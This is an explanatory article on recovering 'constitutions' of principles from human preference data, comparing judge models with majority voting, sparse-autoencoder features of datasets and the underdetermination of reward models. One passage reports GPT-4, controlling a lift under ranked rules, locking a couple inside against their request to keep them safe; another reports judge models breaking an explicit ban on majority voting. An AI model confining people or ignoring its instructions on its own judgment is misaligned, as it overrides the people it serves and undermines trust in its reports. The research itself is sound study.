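With the original principles, the majority count is three points more accurate than the judge on the training pairs, as one would expect, since the researchers chose the principles to suit the majority count. On held-out pairs, its accuracy drops almost nine points and falls below the judge's, which drops only two. The judge may apply the principles more sensibly, or much of its accuracy may never have depended on them, so changing the pairs affected it less.

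The judge and the majority count agreed on 73.4% of the held-out pairs. When they disagree about a pair, exactly one of them matches the annotator, so how often each alone was right can be calculated from the averages. The judge alone was right in about 15% of all pairs, and the majority count alone in about 11%. With ICAI+ principles, agreement rose to 78.4% and these shares fell to about 11% and 10%, so the judge was right only slightly more than half the time when it disagreed with the count.

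Weighting the principles doesn't seem to improve on the majority count. LightGBM could learn to give some principles more weight, yet it did about as well as counting them equally. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports a similar result for scoring rubrics, where neither weights nor a hierarchy brought consistent gains when the criteria and the judgments on each criterion were held fixed. But equally accurate executors can still make different choices. With ICAI+ principles, LightGBM and the majority count both averaged 64.6% accuracy but disagreed on 10% of the pairs.

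The single decision tree did worst, although a tree can represent any rule for combining votes. Clifford and colleagues offer a reason by proving that, for odd d, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, or leaves, to exactly reproduce a majority count of d votes.

If 31 principles each vote for A or B, a path through the tree can end in A only after 16 votes for A, because otherwise the remaining votes could still overturn the result. At most 15 votes are then uncounted, so each such path covers at most 2^15 voting patterns. A wins in half of the 2^31 possible patterns, which is 2^30, so the tree needs at least 2^30 / 2^15 = 2^15 = 32,768 leaves that end in A. A priority rule for the same 31 principles needs only 63 leaves in total.

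A tree with 32,768 leaves is too large to read or to learn from 800 pairs. Trees small enough to read therefore tend to resemble priority rules. With ICAI+ principles, the decision tree and the priority rule agreed on 95.5% of held-out pairs.

### Rewriting principles with counterexamples

ICAI+ improves the principles so that less depends on the executor. It first tests each candidate principle on a few pairs and drops the poor ones. In most of the 18 combinations, it required coverage of at least 2% or 4% and accuracy of at least 55%.

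A principle that passes but has less than 65% accuracy goes back to the language model, along with pairs the principle classified wrongly and pairs it classified correctly. The model must work out when the principle fails and add exceptions or more precise wording, while preserving the correct classifications. The process continues until there are 50 acceptable principles.

For AlpacaEval, the original algorithm produced a principle favouring "more specific and professional language". A principle from ICAI+ favours concrete details about features, except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format. Without this exception, the executor would have to resolve the conflict between detail and brevity itself, so the principle now includes part of the missing decision rule.

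Averaged over the 18 combinations, the coverage of the selected principles on held-out pairs rose from about 17% to 50%, and their accuracy from about 60% to 62%. If each principle were used alone, with a coin flip wherever it didn't apply, these averages would imply that reconstruction accuracy rose from about 51.6% to 56.2%, roughly quadrupling the gain over chance. Yet the whole constitution improved by only four points under the majority count and one point under the judge, which is within the margin of error.

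Overlap probably explains part of the shortfall, since principles about concrete examples, specific details and actionable steps will usually favor the same response. The judge was probably also filling gaps in the narrow principles already, in which case the broader ones only made its additions explicit. Clifford and colleagues conclude that once a constitution's principles reach a basic standard, coverage and accuracy are poor guides to how well it will perform. On Chatbot Arena, adding principles beyond 20 to 30 even made the majority vote less accurate, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

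The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the original algorithm. Findeis and colleagues require principles to have at least 10% coverage, but in 16 of the 18 combinations, at least half of the principles that Clifford and colleagues selected from the original algorithm's candidates had less than that on the training pairs. Some of the advantage of ICAI+ could therefore come from filtering that the original method also had. A separate trial suggests that rewriting helps too, because among principles that had all passed the filter, majority counts were more accurate with rewritten principles than with unrevised ones.

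### One principle, several readings

The votes on a principle depend on which model casts them. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had every model vote on all 60. With the original principles, two models agreed in 82.8% of cases on whether a principle applied to a pair. Where both voted that it did, they agreed on which answer it favoured in 72.2% of cases. When a model repeated the task, its votes matched its earlier ones in 80.5% of cases, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero.

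ICAI+ barely changed this. Agreement between models on the favoured answer rose to 73.0%, while agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%. A principle with exceptions is more precise but harder to apply. Most of the fall came from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model.

GPT-5.4-nano also has a large effect on the other averages. With the original principles, it agreed with the other models on the favoured answer in only 65% to 67% of cases. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another in 78% to 80% of cases, close to the average rate at which a model agreed with itself. Some of the apparent ambiguity in the principles may therefore be due to GPT-5.4-nano's poor reading of them.

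More capable models still disagree about how to apply written principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time OpenAI's full model specification, a detailed document on how the company's models should behave, and asked them whether particular answers complied with it. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the principles. The researchers had designed the scenarios to force a trade-off between two values, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher.

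A ranking of principles doesn't fix their meaning either. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 controls a lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are explicitly ranked. The model has heard that a deadly virus has put the city under lockdown. When a couple ask to go to the lobby, it locks them in the lift to keep them safe, and later releases them because further confinement might do more harm than good. The ranking put preventing harm above obeying orders, but GPT-4 still had to decide what counted as harm, and its decision changed during the dialogue.

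People differ in how they apply criteria too. In MultiPref, another dataset that Pan and colleagues use, four people compare each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. Pan and colleagues applied a fixed rule that picks an answer only if it is better on some criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when applied to that person's own scores, and in 28.8% of the same cases when applied to the average scores of the other three people.

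He and colleagues borrow a remedy from law, where agencies and legislatures clarify statutes that prove ambiguous. They revise a rule so that a panel of models disagrees less about what complies with it. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, this made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent, as did instructions on how to interpret the rules. ICAI+ also rewrites its principles, but to match the annotators' choices rather than to make models agree, which may be why it improved agreement between models so little.

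The principles also depend on which model proposes them. On PRISM, the constitutions produced by DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same on held-out pairs when a judge applied them (65.7% and 66.0%), but their contents differed. DeepSeek's list includes principles about understanding the user's concern and about the context of relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's includes principles that favour inviting the user to elaborate and giving advice on managing cash flow. Readers would form different ideas of what the participants wanted depending on which list they saw.

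### What the judge adds

A defender of judge models can reply that principles are supposed to leave room for judgement. A vote for the shorter answer counts the same whether it is shorter by three words or three hundred. A judge that reads both answers can ignore a trivial difference in length, and can recognise that the person with savings needs a reply to the second question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) argues on practical grounds for giving all the criteria to a judge that returns one overall score, because nobody then has to tune the weights by hand.

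There is also evidence that the approach can work well in training. In an experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model trained on one holistic score reached 47.6, against 29.5 with a standard method that scores each criterion separately. The gain is large, but it is in the quality of the trained model's answers, which the judge may have improved by applying standards that nobody had written down.

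Those unwritten standards are a problem for anyone who wants to explain the annotators' choices, because they could account for much of the judge's accuracy. In Clifford and colleagues' tables, when DeepSeek v3.1 extracted principles from AlpacaEval with the original algorithm, at least half of the 30 selected principles applied to none of the 128 held-out pairs. The judge still matched the annotators on 68% of those pairs, while the majority count matched 62%. In Findeis and colleagues' experiments, a GPT-4o judge with no constitution matched about 73% of choices on AlpacaEval. The two judges' figures come from different models and samples, but they suggest that a judge could reach 68% with little help from the constitution.

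*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) examines more directly how judges use explicit criteria. Judge models gave each answer an overall verdict and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the evaluated models, style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, while conciseness scores correlated only weakly. This suggests that style may drive the overall verdict, though a judge might also give high style marks to whichever answer it already favours.

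*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements of how well a judge's scores on separate criteria predict its overall verdict. With the best-fitting weights, the criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Some of the unexplained variation may be random inconsistency, but at 10%, the written criteria poorly describe how DeepSeek-R1-32B decides.

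Pan and colleagues tested whether six models, acting as judges, would decline to pick a winner when criteria conflict. They gave the models the exact results on five criteria, told them to withhold a verdict if the results conflicted, and explicitly banned majority voting. The models, which ran without step-by-step reasoning, handled every case without a conflict correctly, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the labels of the two answers, 577 of these choices stayed with the same answer, and all 577 followed the majority vote that the instructions had banned.

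When given a rule for handling conflicts between criteria, models with reasoning switched on broke it only twice in 9,720 judgments, so a capable judge can follow such a rule. Without one, the more advanced GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials with conflicting criteria, and in 119 of those it didn't state the premise that its verdict required. Recovered constitutions usually don't include a rule for these conflicts.

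A judge's own preferences can also stop it from following a constitution at all. Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the constitutions that GPT-4o had extracted from the reversed AlpacaEval choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance, although GPT-4o followed the same constitutions with some success. Claude models could use the best of them, with some loss in performance.

Whether the judge's contribution is desirable depends on what the constitution is for. A developer who wants to label new pairs cheaply need not care where the accuracy comes from, at least while the annotators' tastes resemble the judge's. Someone who wants to know why the annotators chose as they did should give more weight to the majority count, which uses only the votes. With ICAI+ principles, the majority count is about one point less accurate than the judge. It still depends on a model to interpret every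 principle before the votes are counted.

Clifford and colleagues also suggest that pairs on which executors or voting models disagree can show where a principle is vague or where the constitution lacks a rule for trading off principles. People can then revise the constitution before anyone trains a model on it.

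## What a dataset can measure and what its annotators express

A constitution can only include preferences that the annotators had a chance to show. If every answer in a dataset is polite, the annotators' choices contain no information about politeness, no matter which algorithm extracts the principles or which executor applies them.

Movva and colleagues make this precise by splitting the creation of a dataset into three stages. Someone writes a prompt p. One or more language models produce two answers, r_A and r_B. An annotator then supplies the label y, which is 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if the second does. The probability of a complete record is a product with one factor for each stage:

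Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p).

A dataset's measurable preferences are the features that vary between the two answers in its pairs, so they depend only on the first two factors. Its expressed preferences are the features that predict the label. For example, if some pairs contrast an answer based on secular values with one based on traditional values, the dataset can measure a preference between them. If the annotators choose the secular answers more often, they have expressed a preference for secular values.

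To see why the contrast is necessary, let s(a) be how secular answer a is, and suppose that the annotators' choices follow

Pr(y = 1) = sigmoid(β · (s(r_A) − s(r_B)) + the effect of all other differences).

Here β is the strength of the preference for secular answers. If the two answers in every pair are equally secular, the inner bracket is always 0. Every recorded choice then has the same probability whether β is 5 or −5, so no analysis of the choices can tell a strong secular preference from a strong traditional one. More annotators wouldn't help, and neither would variety between prompts. If half the prompts lead to two secular answers and the other half to two traditional ones, the dataset looks balanced overall, but the bracket is still 0 in every pair.

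### Finding how the answers differ

Movva and colleagues first look for the preferences a dataset can measure, without using data on which responses people chose. They analysed English conversations from seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of Reddit comments with their upvotes, and the comparisons used to train the Tulu 3 family of open models. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because people may choose those responses for their correctness, which the method is unlikely to detect.

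Like Henneking and Beger, they subtract one answer's embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers, from the other's. They then use a sparse autoencoder instead of sorting the pairs into clusters, because two answers can differ in several ways at once and the autoencoder can describe one pair with several features.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input. The copying is useful because the input has to pass through a limited internal code. An encoder turns the input into the code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. In a sparse autoencoder, most of the numbers in the code are zero for any one input. The usual equations, as given by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, are

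z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here, x is the difference between the two embeddings, z is the code and x̂ is the attempted copy of x. The network learns the values in W_enc, W_dec and b, and TopK sets all but the K largest entries in the code to zero. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂.

Each entry in the code is a feature, and each feature has its own pattern of 1,536 numbers in the decoder. Suppose one feature corresponds to using a list and another to discussing sustainability. If the first answer is a list and the second is an essay on sustainability, the code might contain +1.8 for the list feature, −1.2 for the sustainability feature and zeros elsewhere. The decoder then adds 1.8 times the list pattern and subtracts 1.2 times the sustainability pattern. Because the decoder can use only a few patterns per pair, training favours patterns that recur in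 many pairs, and these often correspond to something a person can name.

Movva and colleagues use 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. The limit applies to batches of pairs, so the network keeps 400 activations in a batch of 100, and pairs whose answers differ in more ways can have more of them. The researchers also changed the standard design to allow negative activations. Without negative activations, a zero could mean either that neither answer has a feature or that the second answer has more of it, and the network tended to learn each feature twice, once for each answer.

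Zhang, Shi and colleagues instead place a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model. They first train the autoencoder on general web text, and the reward model then computes its score as a weighted sum of the active features. There are more than 60,000 features, including one for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. These features can help explain why the reward model gives an answer a high score, but an autoencoder trained on the differences within one dataset describes more directly what that dataset can measure.

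Using 32 features is a compromise. Larger sets were more repetitive and predicted the annotators' choices no better, but they uncovered more differences. On Community Alignment, 24 of 32 features were distinct, compared with 72 of 128. A difference missing from the shorter list may therefore still exist in the data.

### Putting the differences into words

At this point, a feature is only a column of numbers. To describe it, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially active and writes a short phrase for what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different samples of pairs.

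A smaller model then checks each phrase on 300 other pairs. It records +1 if the phrase applies more to the first answer, −1 if it applies more to the second and 0 if it applies to neither. The correlation between these marks and the feature's activations is the phrase's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the phrase with the highest fidelity out of the five, and drop the feature if that phrase's correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

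This test is lenient, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was only 0.33. A phrase may therefore describe its feature only roughly, and the researchers advise looking at examples before relying on the phrase.

On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, although the researchers list about 23 for each of the seven datasets. Simpler ways to break up the embedding differences did worse. An average of 12.7 passed when the researchers used the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most, and only 4.9 passed when they used principal components, a standard statistical method for finding the main directions of variation.

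The features also seem fairly stable. The researchers repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with another embedding model and with a different random starting point, and found similar features each time. But they matched each feature to its closest counterpart, and some matches are loose. For example, they paired a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with one for brief answers that lack detail.

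None of this requires annotators' choices, so a developer can find out what a set of answers would measure before paying people to compare them.

### From a coefficient to a win rate

The third step brings in the choices. For each feature j, Movva and colleagues fit the logistic regression

Pr(y = 1) = sigmoid(α + β_j z_j + γℓ),

where z_j is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference between the answers' word counts. Including ℓ prevents a feature that is common in long answers from getting credit for length alone. A positive β_j means that answers with the feature tend to win.

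Coefficients are hard to interpret, so the researchers convert them into changes in win rate. They refit the regression, leaving out pairs where the feature is inactive and replacing the activation with 1 if the first answer has more of the feature and 0 if the second does. The change in win rate is the average difference between the probabilities predicted for 1 and for 0.

On Chatbot Arena, the change for Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) is +19 percentage points. For answers of equal length, a coefficient of about 0.77 would produce this change. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, formatting should help the first and second answers equally, which makes α about −0.385. If the first answer has the formatting, its predicted chance of winning is sigmoid(−0.385 + 0.77), or 59.5%. If the second answer has it, the first answer's chance is sigmoid(−0.385),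 or 40.5%.

A formatted answer therefore beats an unformatted one about 60% of the time, only 9.5 points above chance. The same halving applies to the other changes in win rate. In Community Alignment, a change of −48 points for narrative prose means prose beats lists about 26% of the time, and a change of −34 points for sustainability means those answers win about a third of the time.

Many measurable preferences have no detectable effect on annotators' choices. On Chatbot Arena, only 7 of the 22 features with an adequate description significantly predict which answer wins. On Community Alignment, 29 of 31 do, but it is the largest dataset, so effects of a few points are easier to detect.

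### How much the features explain

If the features capture what matters to annotators, they should predict choices nearly as well as a reward model given the full text. Movva and colleagues measure this with the area under the curve (AUC). Given one pair in which the first answer won and another in which the first answer lost, the AUC is the probability that the predictor gives the first answer a higher chance of winning in the pair it won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The last column of the table shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

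| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embedding differences | Reward model | Share of the reward model's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

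On Chatbot Arena, a few features per pair predict the choices almost as well as a three-billion-parameter language model. On HH-RLHF they do much worse than the model, and most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since the full embedding differences also do poorly. One likely reason is that the embeddings cover the answers but not the prompt, and whether a refusal is right depends on whether the user is planning a burglary or asking for a recipe. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the answers raised the AUC of the embeddings on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes only a small part of the gap.

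The second test uses the reasons some Community Alignment annotators wrote down. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 checked whether the annotator's reason mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features drawn at random.

This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice. It is weaker evidence about their preferences, because the researchers told GPT-5 to ignore direction. A feature for avoiding discussion of AI would therefore match an annotator who enjoyed that discussion. One annotator loved the idea of an alternative lifestyle in a city's bohemian quarter, and GPT-5 matched this to a feature for recommending places off the beaten path, even though that feature lowers the win rate by 7 points across the dataset. A feature is also active whenever the answers differ in the relevant way, whichever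 answer won, so the test provides little evidence about whether the regression coefficients are right.

Finally, Movva and colleagues ran what they call a basic "sniff test", in which three machine-learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 features that predicted choices on five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful, meaning that someone studying the dataset would want to explore them further. A false description could still be rated both interpretable and helpful.

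### The same instruction with different answers

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation guided by their values, but the answers varied in different ways in the two datasets. In PRISM, answers often differ in whether they engage with the question. One feature separates informative answers from refusals and brief acknowledgements, and another is active when an answer declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic. Each is active in at least a fifth of the pairs. In Community Alignment, the 31 described features include promoting traditional choices that respect authority, focusing on luxury, and offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details, and none concerns refusal.

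Movva and colleagues think the likely cause is how the organisers obtained the answers. PRISM's answers came from many models responding independently, with a setting that makes the output more random, so they varied in style, tone and how far they engaged with the question. Community Alignment used a single model, which kept the style fairly constant, and asked it for diverse values, which varied the content. PRISM can therefore show how participants feel about evasive answers to questions about abortion, but it is poorly suited to showing whether they prefer luxury or budget travel advice.

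The two projects also had different participants, who asked about different things, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. PRISM has features specific to abortion, religion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which must come partly from the prompts. Sampling answers to the same prompts in both ways would separate the influence of the prompts from that of the sampling method.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides a second way to see what datasets can measure. For each of 40 traits, a language model judges which answer in a pair shows more of the trait, or records no difference. The answers differ in their use of bold or italic text in 60% of Chatbot Arena pairs but only 2% of PRISM pairs. They differ in ethical considerations in 19% of Chatbot Arena pairs and 48% of PRISM pairs.

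Measured over all pairs, PRISM participants seem almost indifferent to bold text, because few pairs contained answers that differed in how much they used. When the answers did differ, participants picked the one with more bold text about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 57% on Chatbot Arena. The PRISM figure is uncertain because it rests on only about 160 pairs, but it gives no reason to think that the participants cared less about formatting than Arena's visitors.

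### When a language model proposes the features

Inverse constitutional AI starts from annotators' choices, so it searches only for expressed preferences. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each method per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 features from their method significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from inverse constitutional AI. In a regression that included both sets, 34 of the features and 21 of the principles were significant.

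Inverse constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as preferring direct, specific answers. It missed narrower patterns with large effects, including the preference for Markdown on Chatbot Arena and the aversion to luxury recommendations on Community Alignment. A model that explains one pair at a time may overlook patterns visible only across many pairs, or propose the reasons that seem most respectable.

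The count may overstate the autoencoder's advantage. Its features entered the regression as activations, while a language model had to apply each written principle first. The descriptions of the features have only modest fidelity, so some features might lose much of their predictive power if a model had to apply them from the written phrase alone. The joint regression also penalises overlapping principles, because it splits the credit among them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, inverse constitutional AI did better in the joint regression, with eight significant principles to the autoencoder's four.

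The two methods also miss different things. A model given the prompt and both answers can detect a wrong date or an answer that ignores half of the request. Embeddings of the answers are unlikely to capture such errors, and the most frequent differences in topic and style fill most of a short list of features. Movva and colleagues suggest that the two methods could complement each other, since each found significant features that the other missed.

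### When people fix the list in advance

An older approach is to decide first which features might matter. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) breaks one overall preference into several named features. A prompted language model scores answers on each feature, and a logistic regression combines the scores. The regression gives every feature a weight, so the result is a complete decision rule, unlike a bare list of principles. The method also lets developers control which properties influence the preference model, which might otherwise learn quirks of its training data.

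The developers have to choose features they believe underlie people's judgments, so a preference that nobody anticipated can't appear in the result. Its influence may be attributed to the wrong feature. If annotators dislike moralising but the list includes only length and politeness, the regression may give politeness a negative weight because moralising answers also happen to be polite.

Findeis and colleagues chose the 40 traits in *Feedback Forensics* by hand, drawing on earlier research, online discussions and traits that automatic methods had found. They range from numbered lists and emojis to humour, flattery and refusal. For each trait, the researchers compare the language model's votes with the annotators' choices and calculate

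strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is another name for coverage. The other term, κ, rescales accuracy so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, which means that κ = 2 × accuracy − 1. If a trait has c correct votes and i incorrect votes on N pairs, κ is (c − i)/(c + i) and relevance is (c + i)/N, so

strength = (c − i)/N.

Strength is the quantity that inverse constitutional AI uses to rank its principles, divided by the number of pairs. For the principle about concrete examples in the invented dataset, strength is 24/200, or 0.12. The most strongly encouraged trait on Chatbot Arena, structured formatting, has a strength of 0.17. Choosing responses by this trait alone, and flipping a coin where it doesn't apply, would match 58.5% of choices.

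Weighting by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating the list, but it can also hide strong preferences. One answer was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, and visitors chose the more offensive answer in about 87% of them. Offensiveness would be the most encouraged trait in the dataset if traits were ranked by κ alone, but its strength is 0.005.

A fixed list of traits is only as reliable as the language model that applies it. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs on ten traits. When both they and the model marked a trait as applying, they agreed on which answer showed more of it in 88% of cases on average, but in only 64% for factual correctness. The finding that factual correctness is the third most encouraged trait on Chatbot Arena therefore needs particular caution. Results can also change with the model that applies the list. In a comparison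 of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat with the older GPT-4o, "uses more casual language" had a strength of 0.03 when one model did the labelling and 0.63 when another did.

The list also has gaps, as the researchers acknowledge. None of the 40 traits concerns sustainability, luxury or unusual travel destinations, so testing them on Community Alignment would miss several of the differences the autoencoder found there. The researchers searched 1,000 pairs from MultiPref for other missing traits, using inverse constitutional AI and VibeCheck, which looks for differences in batches of answers. They found that the list lacked level of detail, completeness and technical complexity.

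But the same trial showed why a fixed list might still be useful. The researchers ran each tool once on choices by experts and once on choices by non-experts. Neither tool gave any trait exactly the same name in both runs, which makes it hard to tell whether the two groups wanted different things. A fixed list avoids this problem by keeping the names the same.

Movva and colleagues combined the two approaches to compare datasets. They selected features their autoencoders had found that were general enough to apply elsewhere, then had a language model vote on each feature for 10,000 pairs from every dataset.

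## Why many different rules fit the same choices

Different methods and different language models have recovered different lists of rules from the same choices. Findeis and colleagues accept that the same data can be compressed into more than one constitution.

Underdetermination means that several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well. It has several causes in preference data. The dataset may have too few pairs on which the rival rules disagree, or the formula that links scores to choices may give the same probabilities for different scores. A person's mistakes may be impossible to distinguish from their values. Rules that make different predictions may also be so close in accuracy that a test of ordinary size can't rank them. Collecting more comparisons helps with only some of these problems.

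### Too few comparisons that separate the rules

Suppose an annotator makes these four choices:

| Request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does compound interest work? | 60 words, everyday language, no warning | 210 words, technical terms, warning about risk |
| How do I remove a stripped screw? | 45 words, everyday language, no warning | 150 words, technical terms, warning about eye injuries |
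| Can I freeze cooked rice? | 30 words, everyday language, no warning | 120 words, technical terms, warning about bacteria |
| How do I train for a half marathon? | 90 words, everyday language, no warning | 300 words, technical terms, warning about overtraining |

"Prefer the shorter answer", "prefer the answer in plainer language" and "prefer the answer without a warning" each explain all four choices. Suppose the annotator then sees a fifth pair, about a high cholesterol reading. One answer takes 50 words, uses technical terms and includes a warning. The other takes 180 words, uses everyday language and has no warning. If the annotator picks the first, only the length rule still fits. If they pick the second, the length rule no longer fits but the other two do, and a sixth pair is needed to tell them apart.

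A choice between two answers can at best halve the number of rules that still fit. Seven well-chosen pairs could therefore pick out one rule from 100, as long as the annotator follows one of the 100 and makes no mistakes. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces this idea to query-by-committee, a method from the early 1990s that asks about the cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), some researchers now similarly choose comparisons for reward models by asking annotators about the most informative pairs.

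Most datasets weren't built to separate similar rules, such as "prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the plainer answer". If the two rules disagree on only one pair in 50, a dataset of 200 pairs contains about four that can distinguish them. Annotators who follow the length rule in 75% of such pairs would follow it in no more than two of those four about a quarter of the time. More data of the same kind would eventually show which rule they follow more often, unless the shorter answer is also the plainer one in every pair.

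Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this weakness with a quantity they call connectivity. It compares how much two scoring functions differ on the training pairs with how much they differ on the answers that matter in use, taking the worst case over all functions a reward model could learn. If connectivity is close to zero, two functions can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still rank new answers differently.

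Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had relabelled. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety and had the lowest connectivity to the test pairs, reached 74% and 75% accuracy. The one trained on SHP, a set of Reddit comments, had the highest connectivity and reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback pairs did best, at 82%, despite lower connectivity than SHP. They attribute this to larger gaps between the scores of UltraFeedback's answers. The evidence is weak because there are only four datasets and they differ in many other ways, but the order is what one would expect if missing comparisons leave the model's behaviour undetermined.

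Even a large and varied dataset can't eliminate every rival rule. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds examined later. Similarly, a dataset with no questions about bees can't distinguish "prefer the shorter answer" from "prefer the shorter answer, except on beekeeping". Goodman argued that whether a rule looks contrived depends on the vocabulary one starts with, since a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". He thought that people rightly rely on terms with a long record of use in predictions. In inverse constitutional AI, the language model that proposes candidate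 rules already has such a vocabulary. It suggests politeness and length because people often write about them. This is sensible, but the preference for ordinary rules comes from the model's training text rather than the annotators' choices.

### Different scores with the same probabilities

Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, one can add any function f of the prompt x to the scores of both answers, a and b:

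(r(x, a) + f(x)) − (r(x, b) + f(x)) = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

Adding 7 to the score of every answer about fashion and subtracting 3 from the score of every answer about remote work changes no predicted choice, because each choice is between two answers to the same prompt. Comparing scores between prompts is therefore meaningless unless a further convention fixes the constant added to the scores for each prompt. A high score doesn't show that annotators liked an answer, because they may have disliked both answers to that prompt.

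*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. It shows that equivalent rewards also lead to the same trained model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The ideal result gives answer y the probability

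π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets the size of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. DPO takes advantage of this freedom. From each family of equivalent rewards it uses the one for which Z(x) is 1, and so avoids a sum over all possible answers.

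According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the rewards that would produce the same data lead to the same result in the intended application. For example, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't affect a constitution that picks between two answers to the same prompt, but it can change the results of a system that uses raw scores to decide which users received bad answers.

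The strength of a preference is harder to recover. Skalse and colleagues compare an annotator who never errs with one whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and find that, given unlimited comparisons, the one who errs reveals more. If that annotator picks the tuxedo over the sustainable outfit 82% of the time, the formula implies a gap of about 1.5 between their scores, whereas an annotator who picks the tuxedo every time reveals only the order. The order is enough to choose between two known answers, but choosing between a safe, mediocre answer and a risky one that may turn out excellent or awful also requires knowing the size of the gaps.

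The extra information depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between two options is three times as large when one is chosen 99% of the time as when it is chosen 82% of the time. If the noise instead follows the normal curve, as in psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, the ratio is about 2.5. Most preference datasets also record only one choice per pair, so they don't directly measure how often repeated choices would differ.

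### When the choices don't follow the formula

All of this assumes that Bradley-Terry scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues drop the assumption and begin with what comparisons do contain, which is, for each prompt and pair of answers, the probability that one beats the other. They show that scores can reproduce these probabilities exactly if the dataset's winners and losers arise independently of each other once the prompt is fixed. The score of an answer is then

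r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

where p₊ is the answer's frequency among winners and p₋ its frequency among losers. An answer that appears three times as often among the winners gets a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. A developer can arrange this independence by having one model write good answers and another write bad ones. If the developer instead creates each winner by editing the loser, the formula may not fit.

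Training produces scores even when no set of scores fits the choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, with closeness averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the researchers chose to show.

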